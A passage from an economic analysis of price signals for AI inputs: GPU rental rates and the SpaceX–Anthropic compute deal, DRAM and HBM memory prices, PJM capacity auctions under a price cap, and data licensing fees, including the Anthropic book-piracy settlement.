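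The cluster is a small part of Anthropic's business with SpaceX. In June, Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) put the rent for one SpaceX data centre at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic was to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, with all the agreed capacity delivered. At $5 an hour each, the cluster's 50,000 GPUs bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of the $3.1 billion.

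Anthropic's agreement to rent computing from SpaceX is fairly short-term. After early 2027 it can end with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic executives told financial analysts in November that it would not continue past the middle of that year. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, responded that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more computing. Since Anthropic is spending so much on contracts it can soon leave, it probably could not get enough computing on longer terms when it signed, and probably expects to have other sources later.

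Musk also disputed that prices were falling generally. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, but some tightly connected clusters had become significantly more expensive and SpaceX's average rate was rising. Both accounts can be true. For example, if small clusters make up a tenth of the GPUs and their price falls from $15 to $11, while the price of large ones rises from $10 to $12, the average rises from $10.50 to $11.90.

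GPU-hours in a well-connected cluster are a different product from the same number of hours scattered across several buildings. According to Constantin, SpaceX rented out its Colossus 1 data centre after communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link with the company's other sites. Most indexes do not separate clustered GPU-hours from scattered ones.

Later figures made Musk's explanation harder to accept in full. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis' finding that contract rates for the B300 and the GB300, which is built for large connected systems, fell by 10 percent in November, many of them for the first time. Musk repeated that the average combined prices from two separate markets, and added that SpaceX was urgently looking for GB300s to rent, provided they were already running. He gains from high rates because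 he rents out GPUs, but that search, if genuine, suggests that machines available immediately were still hard to find.

Some of the evidence for a cooldown does not come from SemiAnalysis. Ornn's indexes of actual rentals had all fallen from their autumn highs:

| Chip | Date of the high | Rate in late November | Fall from the high |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |
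| B200 | 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In another of its articles, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers suggested that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed. One would expect this if customers had hoarded GPUs in the spring.

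Ornn's head of markets thought on-demand rates had dropped only once, and slightly, when a new American rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The chief executive of one neocloud estimated that the rule might free a gigawatt of computing for other customers, too little to cause a serious glut. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because B300 rates had peaked about a month before it took effect. Expected supply may have mattered more. JPMorgan estimated 23.3 million new chips for 2027, and SpaceX had good reason to find customers for its existing machines early, because its contracts were mostly short and it had many new machines on the way.

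The evidence on demand was mixed. Ramp, which manages business spending, found that its customers' spending on tokens rose by 42 percent in July but by only 1.5 percent in August and September together and 1.65 percent in October. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier. Lower token prices hold down these figures, so the use of computing may have grown quickly even when spending grew slowly.

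Even after the cuts, SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for Blackwell GPUs, about four times the $2.55 break-even rate calculated above for a B200. SemiAnalysis still expected new Blackwell clusters to be quite profitable. In a glut, owners would compete to fill idle machines, and rates would fall below the break-even rate towards the running cost. The market in late November was still far from a glut, though the quasi-rent had shrunk.

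## Memory prices and electricity prices

GPUs need memory and electricity, which their owners usually buy at prices fixed for months or years by contract or auction. These prices can lag behind the market, as cloud companies' on-demand rates did in early 2026. In the largest American electricity market, a cap also keeps one important price from rising.

### Ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

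DRAM is the working memory of phones, laptops and servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM chips, wired together vertically and mounted next to a GPU, which can then read data much faster.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs, are made from silicon wafers in the same factories, but a gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer. Unless wafer capacity grows, making one more gigabyte of HBM means making about three fewer gigabytes of DDR5.

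This ratio also links the two prices. Suppose DDR5 sells for $5 a gigabyte, and stacking and packaging add $3 to the cost of a gigabyte of HBM. A manufacturer then gains from switching to HBM only if HBM sells for more than $18 a gigabyte (3 × $5 + $3). If DDR5 rises to $10, HBM has to sell for more than $33. But HBM prices adjust slowly, because buyers and sellers usually agree on them well in advance. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, then the latest HBM in wide use. A shortage caused by demand for GPUs can therefore raise the price of memory for ordinary computers before it raises the price of HBM.

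### The memory price record, 2025–2026

Large buyers such as cloud companies and PC makers negotiate contract prices with memory manufacturers, usually every quarter. Traders and smaller firms buy leftover chips at spot prices, which change daily. Spot prices often move first, but they cover a small part of the market. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that in July 2026 contract prices for server memory were surging while the spot market was quiet. Sellers were holding chips back, buyers refused to pay higher prices, and the few enquiries were mostly for DDR4, an older type. Anyone watching only spot prices could have concluded that the shortage was ending.

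Most published contract figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. In the table below, the contract column gives TrendForce's forecasts or estimates for ordinary DRAM, except for the second quarter of 2026, where the figure comes from press reports that TrendForce cited. The revenue figures cover all DRAM, including HBM, and those after the first row are calculated from TrendForce's growth rates and market shares.

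| Quarter | Rise in contract prices | Industry revenue | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | – | $41 billion | 31% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 45–50% | $54 billion | 29% |
| First, 2026 | 90–95% | $97 billion | 81% |
| Second, 2026 | About 80% | $155 billion | 60% |
| Third, 2026 | 13–18% | – | – |
| Fourth, 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |

Compounded, these increases put contract prices in the last quarter of 2026 at six to seven times their level in the third quarter of 2025. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) quoted press figures of about 40 percent for the third quarter and 20 percent for the fourth, which would raise the multiple to more than eight. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers were asking for increases of around 30 percent in July. In all the sources, prices rose in every quarter and the rise slowed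 sharply after June, but their figures for the third-quarter increase differ by a factor of two or more.

On average, buyers paid less than the contract figures suggest. Up to the second quarter of 2026, contract prices rose about fivefold, while industry revenue rose 3.7-fold. Shipments were growing slowly in the quarters for which TrendForce described them, so the average price probably rose less than revenue did. According to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, Samsung's average price rose by about 40 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while its Korean rival SK hynix's rose by about 25 percent. SK hynix sells more HBM, whose contract prices move less. Its long-term contracts were still holding back its prices in 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis*. As with GPUs, the price of a new deal is a better sign of a shortage than the average price,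 which is more useful for estimating how much the shortage has cost buyers so far.

Specialists gave little advance notice of the price surge. TrendForce first forecast a rise of 8–13 percent for the last quarter of 2025. It raised the forecast to 18–23 percent at the end of October, when the quarter was already under way, and later to 45–50 percent, according to TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*. Manufacturers' inventories were a better warning. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described them as almost depleted in November, before the largest price increases.

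### Earlier booms and new factories

DRAM has always had booms. Contract prices rose for nine quarters from mid-2016 to the third quarter of 2018, more than doubling, and then fell by more than half within about a year. A smaller boom lasted for the first three quarters of 2021. The present one had lasted at least six quarters by the end of 2026, and prices had risen much further than in either of the others. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the boom to continue, with quarterly increases shrinking to between zero and 5 percent by the second half of 2027 but no fall in prices. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year.

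Earlier booms ended when new production arrived or demand weakened, which is how a quasi-rent normally disappears. The manufacturers' statements suggest neither will happen quickly. SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold essentially all its memory for 2026. Two months later Micron, the third large producer, said it had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. It also said its new factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. In its July bulletin, TrendForce mentioned new factories from all three companies but still expected demand to outgrow supply in 2027.

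Memory may have remained hard to get in late 2026 even though its price was rising more slowly. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. Manufacturers were expanding their factories, so the sources probably meant the supply left for customers without long-term agreements, not total output. Those customers could have faced a serious shortage even if the quoted price rose only modestly.

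Consumers have already cut back. PC brands are putting smaller drives in mainstream laptops, and high prices are hurting smartphone production, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Buyers of server memory are choosing smaller modules. AI companies have so far outbid other buyers, so memory has limited the number of phones and laptops before the number of AI servers.

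The effect on AI companies is clearer in their budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that capital spending by the big cloud companies would grow by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47 percent of it in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If these companies spent $100 in 2025, the forecast implies the following:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
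| Total capital spending | $198 | $297 |
| Memory and storage | $93 | $202 |
| Everything else | $105 | $95 |

On these numbers, the companies would spend about 50 percent more in 2027 but have about 9 percent less for everything other than memory, including processors and buildings. Memory would then meet Stiglitz's test for a scarce and hard-to-replace input, because its share of spending would keep rising. The forecast may well be too high, because cloud companies would presumably look for ways to use less memory before spending two-thirds of their budgets on it.

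Part of the price may also come from market power. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned about 88 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). In July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) listed "disciplined production cuts" among the reasons memory for televisions and similar products was getting more expensive. The price series looks the same whether a company responds to scarcity by moving wafers from televisions to servers or creates scarcity by leaving wafers unused to keep the price up.

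### Three prices for electricity

Electricity has several prices, which reflect different kinds of shortage. The wholesale energy price is what a generator receives for a megawatt-hour in a particular hour. A grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough electricity to meet demand, and pays every generator it accepts the price of the last offer it needs. This price depends mostly on the weather, fuel costs and which plants are running, so it can rise steeply on a hot afternoon and fall to almost nothing that night.

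In a power purchase agreement, a company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant at a set price, often for 10 to 20 years. LevelTen Energy, which runs a marketplace for these agreements, publishes an index of the 25th percentile of developers' offers, meaning that a quarter of offers are at or below that price. The index for American solar farms was roughly $60 a megawatt-hour in 2025.

Such an index is closer to a break-even cost than to a measure of scarcity. Developers raise their offer prices when interest rates, import tariffs or panel prices go up, even if there is plenty of electricity. Solar farms also produce nothing at night, so a data centre with a solar contract still needs power from somewhere else. But the price agreed today for a plant that opens in three years does reflect what both sides expect electricity to be worth then.

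The third price is for capacity. Some grid operators pay generators for promising to be available when demand is highest, whether or not they run. Operators buy these promises in auctions years in advance, so the capacity price comes closest among electricity prices to an early warning of shortage.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve and invites offers to supply the total. As in the energy market, all successful bidders receive the same price, here in dollars per megawatt per day.

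After the price jumped in the auction for 2025/26, PJM agreed with the states' governors and the federal energy regulator, FERC, to set a minimum and a maximum price. Every auction since has ended at the maximum. The table uses results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), including simulated prices without the limits.

| Delivery year | Price | Simulated price without a cap | Target reserve | Actual reserve | Shortfall |
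|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 17.7% | 20.4% | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 17.8% | 18.5% | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | 18.6% | 18.9% | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 6,831 MW |

PJM (2025) first gave the shortfall for 2027/28 as 6,623 megawatts and later corrected it slightly. PJM had bought enough capacity in every earlier auction since they began in 2007. It aims for a system that runs short on only one day in ten years, and a smaller reserve makes shortages more likely than that, though it does not make blackouts certain.

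Once a price reaches its cap, it no longer indicates how severe a shortage is. Suppose a grid needs 100 plants, but only 95 offer to run for less than the cap, and the owners of the rest want more than the cap. The price rises to the cap, and the grid is 5 plants short. If demand then grows to 110 plants, the shortage triples to 15, but the price stays the same. An analyst can therefore track scarcity through the price only until it reaches the cap, and after that through the size of the shortage.

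PJM's results follow this pattern. From 2026/27 to 2028/29, the actual price fell by 1.3 percent, while the simulated price rose by 43 percent and a shortfall of nearly 7,000 megawatts appeared. The last price drop, from $333.44 to $325, came from an adjustment for the reliability of the reference power plant PJM uses to set the cap, not from a change in supply or demand.

The simulations assume that owners would have made the same offers without a cap, which PJM acknowledged it cannot know. Under that assumption, abolishing the cap in the latest auction would have raised the price by 71 percent and PJM's payments by $13.3 billion, but secured only 77 more megawatts, about 1 percent of the shortfall. Higher prices could still bring more supply later. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) warned that the cap could discourage investment and lead owners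 to sell their capacity to neighbouring regions that pay more.

### How reliable the shortfall is

PJM calculates the shortfall by comparing the supply it has bought with a requirement based on its own forecast of peak demand. For 2028/29, each megawatt of forecast peak demand added 0.94 megawatts to the requirement. A forecast about 7,300 megawatts (4.4 percent) lower would have removed the shortfall.

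Data centres are a large and uncertain part of that forecast. PJM's market monitor, the independent body that checks the auctions, attributed to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In November 2026, the monitor and state representatives of electricity customers asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Removing them would reduce the measured shortage without adding any power plants. That would make sense if the data centres brought their own power or agreed to switch off at peak times, but otherwise the physical shortage would remain.

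In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They had argued earlier that the auction's design and PJM's modelling were the main reason household bills rose by about 20 percent. If they are right, both the price and the shortfall overstate how scarce power is. But errors in the model would not explain why supply has grown so slowly. The auction for 2026/27 attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts, and the auction for 2028/29 attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades.

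PJM planned to start buying extra supply outside the normal auctions on 30 September. It calls this a backstop purchase, but the term is unrelated to Nordhaus's backstop. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed it.

### Whether the capacity price warned in time

For a decade, auction prices showed no sign of a shortage. The price fell from $164.77 for 2018/19 to $28.92 for 2024/25. PJM still had more plants than it needed, although about 54 gigawatts had closed between 2011 and 2023. In January 2024, PJM tripled its forecast of demand growth, and in the July auction the price rose more than ninefold.

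The price jump came almost three years before the first year with a shortfall, which begins in June 2027. This warning came too late for anyone starting a new gas plant, which PJM estimates now takes 44 months, up from 24 in the past. A new data centre can start drawing a gigawatt within 12 to 18 months.

The way PJM counted supply probably delayed the price signal. Until the 2025/26 auction, PJM overstated how available many plants would be in the most critical hours, such as very cold mornings when many gas plants fail at once. Its shortfall report suggested that better accounting might have revealed the coming shortage much sooner. Owners and buyers were reacting to the same flawed figures, the kind of shared error that Norgaard worried about.

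### Queues, lead times and local opposition

Other limits on electricity barely affect its price. Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre and is willing to pay $500 a megawatt-hour, but the local utility cannot connect it before 2030. Until then, the company's demand is recorded only in the connection queue. The data centre buys no electricity, so it does not affect the wholesale price, which may stay at $50.

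New power plants wait in queues as well. Most projects that could have opened by June 2027 applied for a connection between 2015 and 2021, so their owners planned them when capacity was cheap. PJM has since reformed the process and now expects to study a new application in one to two years. About 57 gigawatts of projects have finished their studies and can go ahead, but many have not begun construction.

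A shortage of power-plant equipment appears first in delivery times and equipment prices, and reaches electricity prices years later, if at all. Delivery times for gas turbines, and for the large transformers that connect plants to the grid, have grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. A turbine manufacturer with a full order book can raise its prices, which makes future power plants more expensive. But higher turbine prices don't change the running cost of existing plants, which determines today's energy price.

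Local governments can also block a project that has everything else it needs. PJM found that permitting accounted for 29 percent of the changes to construction schedules since 2023. It cited an estimate from Columbia University's Sabin Center that developers cancel at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects while seeking approval for a site.

Votes against data centres are even harder to detect in electricity prices, because rejecting a data centre reduces demand for power. If a town rejects a 300-megawatt data centre, the local price of electricity may be lower than it would have been. An analyst who looked only at that price would think power had become more plentiful, when AI companies had just lost a place to use it. The price of land with planning permission and a grid connection would be a better indicator, but owners rarely publish it.

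These physical signs are also imperfect. Developers can apply for several connections and build only one project, which makes the queue overstate real demand. Since 2020, developers in PJM's region have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of power projects that already had signed connection agreements, more than half of them gas plants. The wait between a firm order and delivery is harder to inflate than the number of applications, though customers who order turbines early out of fear can lengthen it too.

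### How expensive electricity could become

Electricity prices would have to rise a great deal before AI companies cut back, because chips cost so much more than the power they use. According to SemiAnalysis, 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At $60 a megawatt-hour, power for each chip costs 13 cents an hour, or 16 cents per paid hour if customers use the chip 80 percent of the time.

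In the earlier calculation, the break-even rental rate for a B200, which uses somewhat less power than a GB300, was about $2.55 an hour. Interest and depreciation on the machine make up $2.15 of this, or 84 percent. Electricity would make up only about 6 percent even if the B200 used as much power as the GB300.

| Price of electricity per MWh | Electricity per paid hour | Break-even rental rate | Increase |
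|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.16 | $2.55 | – |
| $120 | $0.32 | $2.71 | 6% |
| $240 | $0.63 | $3.02 | 19% |
| $600 | $1.58 | $3.97 | 56% |

At the B200's late November rental rate of $9.07 an hour, an owner could have paid about $2,500 a megawatt-hour for electricity, more than 40 times the price in the example, and still broken even. In a glut, with rental rates close to cost, the break-even electricity price would be much lower.

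By the same arithmetic, lifting PJM's cap would probably not have made data centres use much less electricity. For a data centre that runs all day, a capacity price of $325 adds roughly $14 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, and the simulated price of $554.72 would add about $23. The difference is less than 3 cents per paid GPU-hour. Households and ordinary factories would feel the increase far more and probably cut back first.

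Delays cost AI companies much more than expensive power does. A $47,000 machine waiting for a grid connection costs its owner about $1,250 a month in interest and lost value, more than the $1,100 of electricity it would use in a year. The company would therefore gain by paying double for electricity all year if that got the machine running a month earlier. This helps explain why the length of the wait is a better measure of scarcity for AI companies than the price of power.

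Memory prices affect the cost of a GPU-hour more than electricity prices do. TrendForce expects HBM4, the generation after HBM3e, to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte. At those prices, the memory for a 200-gigabyte GPU would cost $4,800 to $8,800. The $4,000 difference would add about 18 cents to each paid hour, slightly more than the entire hourly cost of electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour.

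## Data licensing fees

Two companies can train models on the same newspaper archive, but they cannot use the same GPU-hour or megawatt-hour. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls data nonrival in principle, because reusing it leaves just as much for everyone else. Copying text also costs almost nothing, so that cost can't explain why AI companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year for some of it.

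### What the fee pays for

A licence can give an AI company access to text behind a login or in a private archive, and permission to copy work under copyright. It can also provide news and discussion that appeared after the model's training ended. It removes the risk that the publisher will sue over the licensed use. In May 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

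A publisher's minimum licence fee depends mainly on how many readers it expects to lose to the chatbot, and the most an AI company will pay depends on its alternatives. Suppose an archive would add $30 million to the value of a model, but the company could copy it without permission and run a 20 percent risk of a $100 million judgment. The company will pay at most $20 million for a licence, which is the expected cost of the judgment. If a court ruling cuts the risk to 5 percent, the maximum drops to $5 million, even though the archive would still add $30 million to the model's value.

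Individual authors have little bargaining power. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) explains that one work adds almost nothing to a huge training set, so companies negotiate over whole collections. According to the Reuters Institute, even publishers are in a weak position, because there are many of them and only a handful of buyers. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that most news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit.

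Hotelling's argument fails here too. Unlike a mine owner, a publisher can license the same archive to one company this year and another the next, so it usually gains nothing by waiting.

### The disclosed deals

Most of the figures below come from Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) and from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The figures for Axel Springer and the Times of India come from *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list by the trade site Everything-PR. Many of the figures are press reports that the companies have not confirmed.

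| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported sum | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock – Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | 2021–2024 | $25–30 million per deal | Several years |
| Axel Springer – OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year | Three years |
| Reddit – Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not stated |
| Informa – Microsoft | May 2024 | More than $10 million at first | Three further yearly payments |
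| Dotdash Meredith – OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Several years |
| News Corp – OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million | Five years |
| HarperCollins – Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book | Not stated |
| Wiley – Anthropic, Amazon, Perplexity | 2024 | $23 million | Limited, length not stated |
| Freepik – unnamed AI companies | 2024 | About $6 million for 200 million images | Not stated |
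| New York Times – Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years |
| News Corp – Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years |
| Times of India's publisher – OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year | Not stated |

Only the HarperCollins deal allows a rough estimate of the price per word. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put a typical novel at 70,000 words. If the HarperCollins titles, which are non-fiction, are about as long, the $5,000 Microsoft pays per title comes to 7.1 cents a word, or about $54,000 per million tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. A 300,000-word textbook at the same fee would cost 1.7 cents a word.

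Nobody could pay the HarperCollins rate for all of a model's training text. Fifteen trillion tokens, the amount of public internet text at which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas place the "data wall", would cost about $800 billion. The British parenting forum Mumsnet has more than six billion words, worth about $430 million at the same rate. Its founder says that when Mumsnet offered OpenAI a licence, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data that was not easily accessible online. Even a large collection can therefore earn no licensing fees if the buyer already has access to it.

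The total number of words covered by the news deals is not public, and part of the money pays for articles written after the companies signed.

### Rulings and deals in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a case brought by authors against Anthropic that American law allows companies to train on books they have acquired lawfully. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling still stands, though dozens of other copyright suits are undecided. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training during its trial against Stability AI, and in November 2025 the judge largely sided with Stability.

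HarperCollins and Microsoft made their deal seven months before Alsup's ruling. If other American courts follow the ruling, a company that can buy a book for $20 has little reason to pay $5,000 for permission to train on it. Permission to train would then become cheap, while access to private archives and fresh news would keep its value.

Recent deals fit that expectation. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 public deals by September 2026, found that training was becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). More of them now pay for content that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. In March 2026 the British publisher Reach agreed to a usage-based fee from Amazon for content used by Amazon's AI model and voice assistant. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies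 and Guaglione, 2026) described a similar move by Google.

In November, Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers' content for AI search under a shared licence (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Payments depend on how much of an article the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Publishers may earn less when the product uses an article only to check a fact, according to a summary by Deck (2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

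Anthropic had long argued that training is fair use and therefore needs no licence. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reported that the company made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, in early November. The deal reportedly covered live election results, which no archive could supply. Later that month, Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multi-year agreement between those two companies.

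Usage-based payments make total income a poor guide to price. If the fee per use halves while chatbots use a publisher's articles four times as often, the publisher's income doubles.

### The authors' settlement

The largest payment for text so far compensates authors and publishers for past copying. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate libraries, which Alsup's ruling did not excuse. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Silicon Canals reported that the settlement covers 482,460 works, or $3,109 each before costs, and that Anthropic is paying in four instalments up to September 2027. Authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

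Publishers often take half. Bloomsbury expected $1,500 for each of 14,087 titles, or about $21 million, as Strauss (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, noted.

The $3,000 figure reflects copyright law more than the usefulness of the books. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the judge compared it with the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement. The legal maximum is $150,000, so a trial could have led to a much larger or smaller award.

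The settlement gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future. It releases only claims about acquiring and copying them up to 25 August 2025, and it requires the company to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models was trained on them, although the Associated Press described the books as training material for Claude. The $3,000 per book is therefore not a market price, and including the settlement in a yearly total of licence fees would make text look suddenly scarce.

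### Newly made data

AI companies also pay people to produce new data. Mercor, which hires specialists to write and check material for AI labs, had annualised revenue of about $450 million in 2025. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare its pricing to consulting, with an hourly rate for the expert and an extra charge for organising the work. These rates are closer to an ordinary scarcity indicator than licence fees are, because a physicist cannot spend the same hour working for two labs.

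Labs can also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises tasks and software checks the results. An environment might be a copy of an online shop in which the model has to process orders. None of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list includes a price for one. Such a price would be hard to interpret, because an environment is expensive to build but cheap to copy. If one costs $500,000 to build, a developer with five customers can recover that by charging each $100,000, while a lab that wants it exclusively may have to pay the full amount.

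Synthetic data, which a model generates, is the cheapest training data. If generating good training text costs ten times the $0.75 per million that Anthropic's tokens averaged in late November 2026, and a lab discards 99 of every 100 tokens, the remaining text costs $750 per million tokens, or 0.1 cents a word.

| Source of text | Cents per word | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 0.1 | Ten times the average token price, 1 percent kept |
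| New text at the lowest plausible wage | 0.2 | 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour |
| HarperCollins licence | 7.1 | $5,000 for 70,000 words |
| New text from a well-paid writer | 10 | 500 words an hour at $50 an hour |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 15th edition | 80 | $32 million for 40 million words |

The second and last rows use figures from Kandpal and Raffel, who said they chose a deliberately low wage and typing speed. The writer's wage of $50 an hour is the top of the range they give for data annotation, and the writing speed of 500 words an hour is an assumption.

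Synthetic text acts as a backstop where it is a good substitute, limiting what publishers can charge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it can't fully replace varied real-world data, especially for unusual cases and new subjects. Models also can't generate news, such as yesterday's election results. Synthetic text should therefore limit fees most for general prose and much less for specialist archives and news. Free collections of text whose owners allow reuse also hold fees down. Kandpal and Raffel mention several, each with hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

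### Projections of exhausted public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written and how fast training sets were growing. It projected that, if the trend continued, models would train on datasets about as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies trained models on more text than is most efficient for their size. "Exhaustion" here means that a company has no more public text to add, although it can train later models on the same text.

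The projected date when public text runs out depends much more on how fast training sets grow than on how much text exists. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training sets double every eight months. At that pace, doubling the stock of public text would postpone exhaustion by only eight months.

As of December 2026, the projected range is still in its first year, so the projection has not failed. Whether the limit is close depends on what counts as usable text. Kandpal and Raffel wrote in 2025 that training sets were still a small fraction of the text indexed on the internet, whereas Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say labs are already exhausting public data. Both papers cite Villalobos and colleagues, but they probably differ in how much poor or repetitive text they count.

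Villalobos and colleagues suggested that models might keep improving after the stock of human-written text runs out, through synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training.

If public text were running short and substitutes were poor, AI companies should be bidding up the price of private text. The number of public deals grew from 12 in 2023 to 28 in 2024, then dipped in 2025. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) projected 36 for 2026, but growth in the number of deals does not show that fees are rising.

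News Corp's licensing deals are the closest example of a repeated sale. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay the company a little over $50 million a year, and Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $50 million. The rights may differ. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the first deal as exclusive, though any exclusivity must have been limited. Still, the two deals show no sign of a steep rise in price.

Reddit's licensing income has grown, but not dramatically. Before its 2024 stock market listing, it had licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media. It now reports licensing within "other revenue", which was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 percent from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*). Advertising revenue grew faster, and the figures do not show how much of the growth in other revenue came from higher fees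 and how much from new customers.

Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit also planned to test showing its pages only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from copying them. If other sites do the same, access fees could rise even while people write more than ever.

Data licensing fees have not clearly risen as the projections implied they would. This is only weak evidence that text is plentiful, because fees could also have stayed low if buyers had cheap substitutes, courts ruled in their favour, or sellers had little bargaining power.

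### Reading private, one-off and bundled prices

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 public deals and found no published sum for 57 of them. The other 16 totaled $677.3 million, and the News Corp deal with OpenAI would be more than a third of that. A former Meta dealmaker quoted by Media and the Machine guessed that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. An average of the known fees therefore mostly describes a few large sellers.

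Many payments are also lump sums, which, like the rates in long GPU contracts, stay fixed if a shortage develops later. Buyers may misjudge the data as well, because inspecting it fully before paying would give them the chance to copy it.

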